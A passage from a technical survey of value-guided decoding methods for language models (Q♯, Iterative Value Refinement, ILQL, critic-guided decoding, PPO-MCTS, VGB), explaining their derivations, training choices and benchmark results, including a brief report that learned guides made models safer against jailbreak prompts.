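For the math experiments, Zhou and colleagues collected 16 answers per question and trained for two rounds, since more rounds brought no major improvement. They dropped questions whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong. This avoids training on questions that offer no contrast, but it slightly distorts the success rates. If the base model solves a question 1% of the time, the question is kept only when at least one of the 16 answers is right. On average, 6.7% of the answers to a kept question are then right. The distortion probably matters little for steering, which only compares continuations of the same question.

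### Learning the distribution of rewards

Q♯'s guide predicts how likely each final reward is, rather than predicting the soft value directly. For rewards on a scale, the guide divides the range into bins and gives each bin a probability. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the bin that contains the observed reward. For right-or-wrong answers, the guide needs to predict only the probability of success, and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy.

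A program can compute the soft value at any η from this distribution. For the right branch of the tree, the guide would predict "1 with probability 0.05, otherwise 0". The same prediction gives a soft value of 0.70 at η = 0.1 and 0.08 at η = 1. A guide that had learned only the number 0.70 would need retraining for another guidance strength. (A guide that predicts average rewards also works at every strength, but only with the per-token rule.)

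The cross-entropy loss also suits the way Q♯ uses its predictions. At η = 0.1, predicting 0.001 instead of 0.01 makes a token's weight about ten times too small, while predicting 0.509 instead of 0.5 changes it by 2%. Squared error penalises both errors equally because each is off by 0.009, but cross-entropy penalises the first about 90 times as much as the second.

Every training target in Q♯ is an observed reward, as in CD-FUDGE, whereas CD-Q trains the guide on its own predictions for later tokens. Zhou and colleagues chose observed rewards because training a network on its own predictions is often unstable.

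### The convergence guarantee

Zhou and colleagues prove that the steered model approaches the best possible trade-off as the number of rounds K grows. For right-or-wrong rewards, the total shortfall over all rounds is, with high probability and up to a constant factor, at most

A × {√[β × sum of (1 − p)/p] + β × (largest 1/p)}

A is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and p is the chance that the base model finishes correctly after a given prefix and token. For each round and token position, the sum includes the average of (1 − p)/p over the prefixes that the steered model writes, each followed by a random token. β measures how much worse the guide's predictions are, over all rounds, than the true probabilities. If β stays nearly constant, the total shortfall grows roughly as √K, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the average per round. When nearly all of the base model's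 completions of a prefix earn the same reward, a more general version of the bound grows only as log K.

The proof's two main assumptions are that the guide's network can represent the true reward distribution for every prefix, and that the training method keeps β small compared with the number of rounds. Earlier proofs for this kind of problem needed stronger conditions. For right-or-wrong rewards, the network only has to represent the probabilities of success.

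The guarantee means little for a real language model, however. The bound is very loose for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. The term 1/p is infinite for a prefix that the base model can no longer finish correctly, such as one that already states a wrong final answer. The general version replaces it with a term of at most exp(1/η), which is still 22,026 at η = 0.1. The proof is also for a slightly different algorithm from the one tested, because it inserts a random token at each switch. The experiments omitted this token and ran for only two rounds.

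### Results on mathematics

The main tests used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 500 problems from MATH, a harder set from high-school competitions. The guide had 1 billion parameters, the base models had 8 billion, and η was 0.1. The baseline labelled Controlled Decoding steers by average reward.

| Base model and test | Unsteered | Controlled Decoding | Q♯ | KL, Controlled Decoding | KL, Q♯ |
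|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.80 | 8.69 |

Q♯ gave more correct answers in all four comparisons, but its lead was only 0.6 points on GSM8K and 1.4 to 2.2 points on MATH, where 1.4 points is seven of the 500 problems. The difference in KL divergence is much clearer, since Q♯'s was between a third and a half as large.

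When Zhou and colleagues varied η on GSM8K, Q♯ also had higher accuracy than Controlled Decoding at the same KL divergence. As the guidance strength rose, Controlled Decoding's KL divergence increased sharply, and its answers eventually became worse than the base model's. The factors in the earlier table probably explain this. Llama 3 answers most GSM8K questions correctly, so many prefixes have a high chance of success, and for those prefixes the average-reward rule gives too much weight to small differences.

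Small guides also helped much larger models. On MATH, the 1-billion-parameter guide raised Llama 3.1 70B from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter guide raised it to 64.1%. Llama 3 70B gained less, rising from 45.6% to 46.4% with the smaller guide and 46.7% with the larger one. When the program took the most common result from eight answers, the smaller guide raised Llama 3.1 70B from 69.0% to 72.5%, but Llama 3 70B stayed at about 55.5%. These tests did not include Controlled Decoding.

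All these results fall far short of what an exact guide would achieve. If the base model solves a problem only 1% of the time, exact steering at η = 0.1 would raise that to 99.6%. Accuracy of 78% on GSM8K therefore means the guide often misjudges which prefixes lead to a right answer.

The same guide was more effective when it scored finished answers than when it steered generation. Choosing the best of eight unsteered answers by its score gave 85.9% on GSM8K with Llama 3 8B, compared with 78.4% for steering, and 54.0% on MATH with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 46.7%. The KL divergence of best-of-8 is at most 1.2, less than half of Q♯'s lowest. Best-of-8 needs more computation, though. Counted as in the previous section, it takes about 9 times as much as one unsteered answer, while steering takes about 3.5 times as much. Combining steering and scoring improved accuracy further. On GSM8K, a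 vote among eight steered answers, weighted by the guide's scores, reached 89.2%, compared with 88.5% for eight unsteered answers.

The guide scores the base model's 20 most likely tokens at each step, which worked about as well as scoring the whole vocabulary. To score all 20 in a single pass, the program appends them to the prefix and stops the network from using one candidate when it scores another.

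### Finding a path through a star graph

A separate experiment tested whether a guide can correct a flaw from a model's original training. The task uses a star graph, which consists of several paths that start at the same central point. The model reads a list of the graph's connections, a start and a goal, and must write the path between them. Earlier work had found that models trained to predict the next token learn a shortcut for this task, picking the first step at random and then following that path to its end. With five paths, they reach the goal only 20% of the time.

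Zhou and colleagues reproduced the shortcut in GPT-2 models trained on 200,000 graphs and tried to correct it with another 200,000. Q♯ brought accuracy close to 100%. Fine-tuning with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm, or RPO, a variant of DPO, left accuracy no higher than the shortcut's. DPO itself reduced accuracy to zero on two of the three types of graph because it made both the right and the wrong paths less likely.

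Controlled Decoding did about as well as Q♯, which makes sense because neither fault matters much here. The first step settles whether the path will reach the goal. After that, the reward is almost certain to be either 1 or 0, so the soft value about equals the average reward. The guide was also trained offline, on fixed pairs of one correct path and one shortcut path. The experiment therefore supports guides in general over the fine-tuning methods tested, but not Q♯ over earlier guides.

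### Separating the causes of the improvement

Zhou and colleagues also trained several versions of the guide that differed in one respect each. The table gives accuracy on validation questions.

| Version | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Two rounds, full method | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| One round | 82.3% | 67.4% |
| One round, squared error | 81.4% | 65.4% |
| One round, whole vocabulary scored at once | 81.4% | 66.4% |
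| One round, only one prefix per answer | 80.5% | 64.5% |

The second round of training, the only one with steered text, added 1.2 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on MATH. Using every prefix after the switch instead of just one added 1.8 and 2.9 points. Zhou and colleagues write that this gain was as much as 4%, but their results show at most 2.9 points. Replacing squared error with the distributional loss added 0.9 and 2.0 points.

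Even the small gain from the second round may not come entirely from steered prefixes, because that round also added a second batch of examples to the pool. No version was trained with an equally large second batch from the base model alone, so the effect of the steered text can't be separated from the effect of the extra examples.

One reason for the small effect could be that the steered text was not very different from the text used in the first round of training. Zhou and colleagues observe that Q♯'s answers usually begin much like the base model's, so the first round would already have covered many of the relevant prefixes. Retraining may help more when steering changes the text more.

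In Q♯'s tests, the guide improved when it was trained on every prefix, with the reward of the one observed answer as the target. Hu and colleagues argue that this kind of training is a mistake, because a prefix's value depends on all its possible continuations. But as with CD-FUDGE, the noisy targets are right on average if the base model wrote the rest of the answer, which wasn't the case for the existing datasets that Hu and colleagues used.

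Scoring the whole vocabulary at once, as GenARM and similar guides do, is faster and reduced accuracy by about one point, so it would have been a reasonable compromise here too.

Zhou and colleagues did not compare the soft value with the average reward while keeping everything else the same, and they do not state how they trained the guide for the Controlled Decoding baseline. If that guide was trained on only one round of data or with squared error, those differences alone could account for the 0.6-point gap on GSM8K. The case for the soft value therefore rests mainly on the derivation and on the lower KL divergence, which more data or a better loss would not obviously produce.

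The validation scores are also hard to compare with the test scores. Llama 3.1 8B reached 68.5% on the MATH validation questions but only 46.7% on the test questions. The validation questions came from the original training sets, and the base model may have seen some of them.

### Follow-ups on reasoning models

*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), by much the same group, extends the approach to models that reason at length before they answer. It still separates the model that writes the prefix from the one that finishes it, but drops the retraining. Models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, wrote 14 solutions to each of about 45,000 mathematics problems. For each solution, the smallest model wrote new endings from four random points. A guide with 1.5 billion parameters then learned to predict whether a completion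 would be correct, incorrect or unfinished.

This is offline training on a more varied set of prefixes. The larger models' solutions serve a similar purpose to Q♯'s steered text, because they give the guide better prefixes to train on than the smallest model would usually generate.

The program uses the guide to choose between blocks of 4,096 tokens instead of reweighting individual tokens. It extends many solutions in parallel, generating two blocks for each and keeping the better one. At the end, it takes a vote across the solutions, weighted by the guide's scores. Much shorter blocks gave worse results. The first fault disappears here because the block with the highest chance of success also has the highest soft value.

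The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition problems. Both methods in a row generated about the same amount of text.

| Model | Solutions generated | Plain majority vote | Value-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% |

The smallest model reached 43.2% accuracy with a weighted vote and no search, so the choice of blocks added 2.5 points and the guide's weights in the vote added the rest of the gain. Choosing blocks at random while keeping the weighted vote lowered accuracy, which confirms that the guide's scores for unfinished solutions were useful.

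The improvement shrank to 1.4 points for the largest model. Wang and colleagues suspect that this model's text was becoming less like the guide's training data, although the smaller number of solutions may have contributed. The training data included prefixes from a 14-billion-parameter model, but all the completions came from the smallest model. The guide therefore predicted whether the smallest model could finish a solution, which is a poor measure of what a much stronger model can do. Wang and colleagues recommend training a new guide on completions from a similarly capable model.

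Offline guides can also fail completely. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) could not get Controlled Decoding to improve Llama 3 8B Instruct in two of its test settings, despite trying different reward models, guidance strengths, network designs, and datasets of 10,000 and 20,000 answers. One of the designs had worked in two other settings, where Qwen3-8B wrote the training answers. The paper concludes that the guide's predictions did not meaningfully estimate the final reward, and attributes this to a basic limitation of Controlled Decoding. It did not test a second round of training on steered text, so the failure doesn't show whether Q♯'s loop would have helped.

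*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) combines offline and online data differently. Its value function first trains on offline data, then adapts quickly from a small number of online samples. To evaluate a prefix, it takes as input several other attempts at the same problem and their rewards, and its accuracy rises with the number of attempts. The paper uses the value function to fine-tune language models rather than to steer them.

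## Iterative Value Refinement and ILQL: collecting new data or making more of old data

Q♯ trains its guide on the base model's completions and uses the soft-value formula to account for later steering. A guide can also learn directly from completions that are better than the base model's average. Iterative Value Refinement (IVR), from Liu and colleagues' *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, produces such completions by steering the base model. ILQL, an older method, looks for the best completions in an existing dataset.

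### Two rounds of Iterative Value Refinement

IVR's first round works like CD-FUDGE, with four answers to each prompt. In the next round, the base model writes new answers while the guide steers it at strength 2, and the guide trains on these answers in the same way. Liu and colleagues usually stop after two rounds.

To save time, the program applies the guide only at every second token of a summary and every fourth token in the other tasks. In conversations, applying it at every token took 4.4 times as long and did not increase the reward at the same KL divergence.

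In IVR, unlike in Q♯, the steered model finishes its own answers, so what the guide predicts changes after each round. The table shows the effect in the two-branch example from the previous section, where the left branch always gives a reward of 0.1 and the base model gets a reward of 1 on the right branch only 5% of the time.

| Prediction | Left branch | Right branch, η = 0.1 | Right branch, η = 1 |
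|---|---|---|---|
| First-round guide | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second-round guide | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.125 |
| Soft value | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.08 |

When steering is strong (η = 0.1), the second round corrects the main fault of average rewards. The guide now scores the right branch higher because the steered model nearly always reaches the reward of 1 there. But the prediction leaves out the KL divergence that this later steering adds. At η = 1, that omission makes the guide score the right branch higher even though the left one gives the better trade-off.

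Liu and colleagues define the ideal guide as the expected reward under the best possible policy. They put this into the formula for the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence, but that formula requires the soft value. Another drawback is that the second-round guide predicts rewards for completions steered at strength 2, so it is less accurate if a developer steers at another strength, whereas a Q♯ guide works at any strength.

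### Which model the guide reweights

The paper's equations and its algorithm disagree about later rounds. In the equations, each new guide reweights the original base model with Controlled Decoding's rule. The algorithm instead ends each round by replacing the base model with the steered model. The second guide then reweights a model that the first guide has already reweighted, which gives

new P(x | prefix) ∝ base(x | prefix) × exp(β × [V₁(prefix + x) + V₂(prefix + x)])

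Following the algorithm literally adds another guide to the sum each round, which strengthens the steering and means the program would have to run all the earlier guides too. On the right branch at β = 1, the chance of earning the reward of 1 would rise from 5% to 12.5% after one round, 28% after two and 99.9% after ten. Under the equations, it would stay at 12.5% after the first round.

The experiments probably used the equations' version, because the algorithm returns only one guide. Both versions also collect the same training text in the first two rounds, so the disagreement affects only how the program uses the second guide. The disagreement matters even less for blockwise beam search, the paper's other way of generating text, which uses the guide only to rank candidates. This search generates several continuations of each of several partial answers and keeps those with the highest predicted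 reward.

### Summaries, conversations and instructions

The base model had 3 billion parameters for summaries of Reddit posts and 8 billion for conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The guide and the reward model had 1 billion each. The table gives approximate average rewards with blockwise beam search on 300 test prompts per task.

| Guide | Summaries | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
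| None | 3.2 | not reported |
| ARGS | 3.55 | 2.1 |
| CD-FUDGE | 4.05 | 2.7 |
| Value Augmented Sampling | 4.15 | 2.7 |
| IVR, one round | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| IVR, two rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The second round added only 0.05 for summaries but 0.3 for conversations, where a third round added about 0.05 more. Four answers per prompt worked clearly better than fewer, but a fifth helped only slightly, so more text from the base model probably would not have produced the whole gain of 0.3. This is better evidence for retraining on steered text than Q♯'s tests provide. However, IVR changes both the prefixes and the completions, so it is unclear which helped.

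In conversations judged by GPT-4, IVR also had a higher win rate over the base model (77.52%) than DPO (72.45%), Value Augmented Sampling (68.49%) and IPO (66.55%). By the paper's estimate, training IVR took half as much computation as DPO but eight times as much as Value Augmented Sampling or CD-FUDGE. Part of its lead over those two guides may come from the extra training computation.

When the program reweighted probabilities instead of searching, IVR's reward in conversations was 1.75 at a KL divergence of 0.3. Value Augmented Sampling reached 1.5, and DPO levelled off at 1.65. A high reward doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. For example, one of IVR's sample answers includes the claim that sharks have soft skeletons "and so sharks can't easily go extinct".

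For general instructions, the base model was Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the guide had 1 billion parameters, and the reward model had 8 billion. IVR reached a win rate of 26.0% on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 to compare answers with those of a reference model and corrects for the advantage of longer answers. CD-FUDGE and Value Augmented Sampling both scored lower.

The same guide also worked on other sizes of Llama. Blockwise beam search raised the average reward by 11.5 points for a 1-billion-parameter model and 12.8 for an 8-billion-parameter one, compared with 11.8 for the model that had written the training answers.

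Liu and colleagues also tested guides against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They trained one guide on answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct and another on answers from an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B. A safety classifier judged the answers to 200 harmful prompts.

| Model | No guide | Guide from the safety-trained model | Guide from the uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
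| Safety-trained | 92.9% safe | 96.1% | 97.5% |
| Uncensored | 65.3% safe | 81.0% | 86.2% |

The guide from the uncensored model did better on both, perhaps because its training data included more unsafe answers. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that more varied answers helped, but they did not test this.

IVR's training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. IVR also needs a reward model that can score new answers, which a developer with only old conversations and their outcomes doesn't have.

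### ILQL: the best behaviour in a fixed dataset

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues introduced ILQL for such data in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022). They fine-tune GPT-2 Small on the dataset to serve as the base model, and train a guide on the same texts and their rewards. The guide outputs Q(prefix, x), which predicts the reward if token x comes next, and V(prefix), which predicts the reward before the next token is chosen.

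If V were the average of the Q values, the guide would learn how well the dataset's writers usually do. Taking the highest Q value in the vocabulary would be a way to learn how well a writer could do, but most tokens never follow a given prefix in the data, so their Q values are unreliable and the maximum tends to be an overestimate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) avoids this problem with *expectile regression*, which uses only the choices in the data.

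Expectile regression multiplies the squared error by τ when the observed value is above the prediction and by 1 − τ when it is below. At τ = 0.5, the best prediction is the average. At τ = 0.9, the loss for predicting too low is nine times the loss for predicting too high by the same amount, so the best prediction moves towards the highest values.

Snell and colleagues give film comments as an example. Comments that begin "The movie was" tend to be good and those that begin "The movie wasn't" tend to be bad, but the very best ones also begin "The movie wasn't". Suppose that every comment with the first opening earns 5. After the second opening, one comment in five continues with "just" and earns 10, while the others continue with "good" and earn 0. The best prediction m for "The movie wasn't" then satisfies

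τ × 0.2 × (10 − m) = (1 − τ) × 0.8 × m

| τ | Value of "The movie was" | Value of "The movie wasn't" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 3.7 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 6.9 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 9.6 |

At τ = 0.9, the guide prefers "wasn't", which is right if later steering can then pick "just".

Training repeats two updates. The first moves V(prefix) towards the τ-expectile of Q over the tokens that follow the prefix in the data. The second uses ordinary squared error to move Q(prefix, x) towards V(prefix + x), or towards the reward if the answer is complete. Kostrikov and colleagues keep the updates separate because a high reward can come from luck as well as from a good choice of token. If the same comment earned 10 from one reader in five and 0 from the others, Q would average the rewards to 2. An expectile taken directly over the rewards would be higher, as if the writer could choose the reader.

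Kostrikov and colleagues prove that V approaches the value of the best behaviour supported by the data as τ approaches 1. That behaviour can combine good parts of several mediocre attempts. In six maze tasks, whose data contained few or no near-perfect routes, their method averaged 63 points out of 100, compared with 21 for a method that learned average values. On simulated running and hopping, where many recorded attempts were already good, the two methods scored about the same.

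Text offers fewer chances for such combinations because two long texts rarely share a prefix, whereas many routes through a maze can pass through the same place. Most prefixes in a dataset have only one next token, so the expectile is just that token's value. ILQL therefore relies on the network to generalize across similar prefixes.

### Steering with Q and V

To generate text, ILQL computes

new P(x | prefix) ∝ base(x | prefix) × exp(β × [Q(prefix, x) − V(prefix)])

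V(prefix) is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the program rescales the probabilities. The rule is therefore the same as Controlled Decoding's, except that it uses values of better-than-average behaviour instead of average rewards. One run of the guide gives Q for every token in the vocabulary. An extra term in the training loss lowers Q for tokens that don't appear in the data, because the base model may still give them a small probability.

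Like the soft value, an expectile lies between the average and the maximum, but it does not correspond to a fixed guidance strength. If the base model continues the comments as the dataset does, the soft value of "The movie wasn't" at η = 2 is 6.8, almost the same as the expectile at τ = 0.9. But if only 2% of the comments continued with "just", the soft value would be 2.7 and the expectile 1.6.

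Choosing τ is therefore a practical problem. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) notes that the best τ often depends on the task and dataset and is hard to choose without new data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nevertheless presents the expectile as a way to improve on a dataset without relying on actions the dataset does not support.

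### ILQL's results on games, questions and comments

Snell and colleagues compared ILQL with the same method at τ = 0.5, which learns average values. This isolates the effect of the expectile better than comparing separately designed guides. One task was the word game Wordle, with data reconstructed from about 215,000 games that people had shared on Twitter. In another, the model asked questions about a hidden image until a program could roughly identify it. In both tasks, the model lost one point for every unsuccessful turn. Two variants of the image task also deducted two points when a question got a yes-or-no answer, and the stricter variant applied the same deduction to vague replies such as "I can't tell".

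| Method | Wordle | Image questions | Yes/no penalty | Stricter penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on all the data | −2.61 | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Fine-tuning on the best data | −2.38 | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Steering with τ = 0.5 | −2.23 | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| ILQL | −2.13 | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

The expectile made the most difference with the stricter penalty, where the recorded questions suited the reward least. It made no difference on the original image task, where the data were already close to optimal. Even with the penalties, most of the improvement over fine-tuning on all the data came from steering with average values (τ = 0.5). The best τ was 0.8 for Wordle, 0.7 for the yes-or-no penalty and 0.9 for the stricter one. Snell and colleagues reported the best of twelve settings for ILQL and of four for τ = 0.5, so the comparison slightly favours ILQL.

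They also used the guide to fine-tune a model instead of steering one. With the yes-or-no penalty, the fine-tuned model scored −5.96, a little worse than steering, and its results depended far more on the settings.

In a test on 4 million Reddit comments, ILQL's replies earned a perfect score for avoiding toxicity and 9.83 out of 10 for predicted upvotes, compared with 7.06 for fine-tuning on upvoted comments. But at these settings ILQL wrote almost the same reply every time. Snell and colleagues measured variety by entropy, which is log N for a model that chooses equally among N replies. The entropy was 0.18 for ILQL's upvote replies, equivalent to choosing equally among 1.2 replies, and 101 for the fine-tuned model. With weaker steering, ILQL's entropy was 39 and its upvote score was 6.29, both lower than the fine-tuned model's.

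ILQL produced less toxic text than fine-tuning on non-toxic comments. At an entropy of about 80, its average penalty was 0.12, compared with 0.74 for fine-tuning. However, steering with τ = 0.5 gave a similar trade-off between toxicity and variety. ILQL used τ = 0.6 on Reddit, which is close to an ordinary average.

These results come from a base model with about 124 million parameters and mostly narrow tasks. Liu and colleagues did not include ILQL in their experiments, so the results don't show whether two rounds of new data help more than making better use of old data.

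### Critic-Guided Decoding

Reinforcement learning often trains an *actor*, which chooses what to do, together with a *critic*, a value function for the actor's behaviour. *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022) keeps the language model frozen as the actor and trains only the critic. The language model generates texts, a classifier scores them, and the critic learns from the scores with a method closely related to TD(λ). To steer generation, the program applies the exact rule for attributes using the critic's predictions V, multiplying the base probability of a token x by V(prefix + x) / V(prefix). It adjusts only the ten most likely tokens, so dividing by V(prefix) matters here because it keeps them on the same scale as the rest.

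The training texts come from the unsteered model, so training is offline despite the actor-critic framework. Kim and colleagues raise the sampling temperature, to 2 in the topic experiment, to give the critic more varied examples. The critic therefore learns how the model finishes texts at the raised temperature, which can differ from how it finishes them at the normal temperature.

In direct comparisons on topic control, raters found the critic's texts more relevant than FUDGE's 53% of the time and less relevant 32% of the time. On topics missing from the critic's training, 73% of its texts were on topic, compared with 89% for the trained topics. Its reward model could score relevance to any topic, whereas FUDGE needed a word list for each one.

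When the task was to write positive film reviews, an automatic classifier rated 57% of GPT-2 Medium's texts as positive, compared with 84% for GeDi and 90% for the critic. Human raters saw no difference in positivity between GeDi and the critic, but found the critic's texts more fluent. Fine-tuning GPT-2 with PPO instead of guiding it with the critic reached 94%, and adding the critic to the PPO-trained model raised this to 99%.

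### Reusing PPO's value model

PPO trains a critic, or value model, which developers usually discard when training ends. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, keep it to guide the PPO-trained model. It learns from prefixes the policy generates as it improves, so its training text resembles the final policy's output. Its predictions also subtract the penalty for moving away from the original model, while the predictions of IVR's guide don't include that penalty.

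Their method, PPO-MCTS, uses Monte Carlo tree search to look several tokens ahead. For each token of the answer, the program repeats these steps:

1. It follows a path of possible next tokens, favouring those with a high estimated value and those that are likely under the model but have had few visits.
2. When it reaches a prefix that it hasn't examined yet, the value model scores that prefix, and the program adds the most likely next tokens as new branches.
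3. It updates the estimates for all the earlier prefixes on the path.

After 10 to 50 repetitions, the program chooses the next token mainly by how often the search visited each candidate. A token that looks good at first gets fewer further visits if its continuations turn out badly.

The main test asked a PPO-trained GPT-2 Large to continue negative openings positively.

| Method | Positive continuations | Perplexity |
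|---|---|---|
| PPO-trained model | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| Best-of-50, chosen by the value model | 51.5% | 3.56 |
| Best-of-50, chosen by the reward model | 72.2% | 3.58 |
| Value model chooses each token | 62.5% | 4.94 |
| Tree search with the reward model | 81.0% | 3.80 |
| Tree search with the value model | 86.7% | 3.42 |
| PPO with nine times more training steps | 86.3% | 4.12 |
| Longer PPO and tree search | 96.2% | 3.82 |

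The value model guided the search better than the reward model, even though the reward model was better at evaluating finished texts. PPO trains its value model on prefixes but not on the finished text, which probably explains why the value model didn't help with best-of-50.

The method that chose each token by value did much worse than tree search. It sampled from the model's ten most likely tokens by value alone, and in a chatbot test it cut the average reward from 1.72 to 0.89. These low scores don't show that tree search is necessary, because the usual reweighting rule, which also uses the tokens' probabilities, might have done better.

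Tree search gave smaller gains on the other tasks. On toxicity, it lowered the average highest score from 0.188 to 0.124. For the chatbot, it raised the reward only from 1.72 to 1.75, and human raters preferred its answers by a margin of five percentage points. Liu, Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate that generation takes 2S times as long with S repetitions per token, or 40 times as long in the chatbot test, although reusing parts of the tree reduces this. Tree search also requires a saved value model. Developers who release a PPO-trained model rarely include one, and DPO doesn't train one.

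## VGB and twisted sequential Monte Carlo: correcting a faulty guide during generation

Better training reduces a guide's errors but doesn't remove them. Per-token steering can turn small errors into large ones, because it relies on the guide at every token and never revises a token it has chosen. VGB and twisted sequential Monte Carlo correct for the guide's errors during generation. VGB can erase tokens, while twisted sequential Monte Carlo grows several texts in parallel and replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger ones.

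### How small errors add up

Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a base model that writes each of three tokens, a, b and c, with probability 1/3. The target excludes every answer that contains a c. The exact guide scores a prefix by the share of the base model's completions that succeed. With m tokens left, that share is (2/3)ᵐ if the prefix contains no c, and 0 otherwise. Exact steering would therefore write a and b equally often.

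Suppose the guide overrates every prefix that ends in a by 10% and is otherwise exact. At each step, a gets 1.1 times the weight of b, so the steered model picks it with probability 1.1/2.1, or 0.524. The last column of the table gives the *total variation distance* from the target, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of answers. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common.

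| Length of answer | Average number of a's, exact guide | Average number of a's, faulty guide | Standard deviation | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 524 | 16 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 50 | 0.98 |

The average shift grows in proportion to length, but the random variation grows only with the square root of length. A constant 10% error therefore has little effect on a short answer but a large effect on a long one. No answer contains a c, so a test that checked only for the attribute would not detect the shift.

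In a second example, the tokens are 0 and 1, the base model writes them equally often, and the target multiplies an answer's probability by e for every 1 it contains. Exact steering picks 1 with probability 0.73. A guide that is one step late gives each prefix the exact score of the same prefix without its last token. All candidates for the next token then get the same score, so steering has no effect, even though every score is within a factor of 2 of the correct one.

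Real guides may have a similar delay. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that a complete segment of text is often easier to score than an incomplete one, so a guide's score may not reflect a mistake until a few more tokens have been generated.

### Consistent guides

Errors accumulate in the first example because, at each step, per-token steering divides each candidate's weight by the total for all candidates. With an exact guide, this total equals the prefix's score, so the scores cancel from one step to the next.

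With the faulty guide, the scores no longer cancel. If the exact score of a prefix is V, the guide's score is 1.1V when the prefix ends in *a* and V when it ends in *b*. In both cases, the guide's scores one token later average 1.05V under the base model. Each *a* therefore multiplies the answer's probability by 1.1/1.05 ≈ 1.048 relative to its correct value, and each *b* multiplies it by 1/1.05 ≈ 0.952.

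A guide is *consistent* if its score for every prefix equals the base model's average of its scores one token later:

score(prefix) = sum over all tokens x of base(x | prefix) × score(prefix + x)

All the scores in the middle of an answer then cancel, which leaves

steered(answer) = base(answer) × score(finished answer) / score(empty answer)

Errors can enter only through the first and last scores, so they don't build up with length. A consistent guide is the exact guide for some target, though not necessarily the intended one. In the three-token language, for example, a consistent guide might overrate by 10% any finished answer that ends in a. This would bias only the last token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would contain 500.02 a's on average instead of 524.

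This is why Meng and colleagues could prove a much tighter limit on the effect of errors for consistent guides (see the section on FUDGE).

A consistent guide can still be inaccurate. For example, a guide that gives every prefix and every finished answer the same score is consistent but has no effect.

Some guides are consistent by construction, such as the ratio of a prefix's probability under a fine-tuned model to its probability under the base model. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that consistency may explain why such implicit guides have seemed better at per-token steering than guides trained to predict rewards directly.

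Other guides have to learn consistency. NADO, Meng and colleagues' method, predicts the chance of success after every possible next token in a single pass. During training, the program averages these predictions, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and compares the average a with the guide's prediction b for the present prefix. It then adds a multiple of this penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss:

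a × log(a/b) + (1 − a) × log[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]

The penalty is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no events with probabilities a and b. It is zero when a and b are equal, 0.02 when a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, and 0.37 when a is 0.9 and b is 0.5. Meng and colleagues multiplied it by 0.1 for formal translation and by 1 for texts that had to include given keywords.

On the keyword task, they also trained NADO without the penalty. After long training, its texts still contained the keywords but declined in quality. With the penalty, quality was much more stable. As in the three-token example, the guide's errors distorted the rest of the text without affecting the constraint. When the base model already took the keywords as input, NADO with the penalty raised the share of keywords covered from 87.0% to 97.1% and BLEU from 23.5 to 30.8.

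*DiNADO* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that NADO relies heavily on this penalty. NADO also learns poorly when the attribute is rare, because its training gradients nearly vanish. DiNADO handles the overall scale of the next-token scores separately at each step, and improved results on both the translation and keyword tasks.

CD-Q, from Controlled Decoding, also trains its values to be consistent. But it steers with the exponentials of those values, which do not satisfy the same consistency condition, so its errors can still accumulate.

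### VGB: erasing tokens as well as adding them

VGB stands for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. Rohatgi and colleagues treat generation as a random walk on a tree. The root is the empty answer, each branch adds one token, and each leaf is a finished answer of H tokens. Per-token steering only moves from the root towards a leaf, but VGB can also move back towards the root.

At each step, VGB gives every possible move a weight:

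- adding token x: base(x | prefix) × score(prefix + x)
- erasing the last token: score(prefix)

VGB then picks a move at random in proportion to these weights. It can't erase at the root or add at a leaf. In the theoretical version, it also stays put with probability 1/2 at each step. Otherwise it would alternate between even and odd lengths and never settle into a stable distribution.

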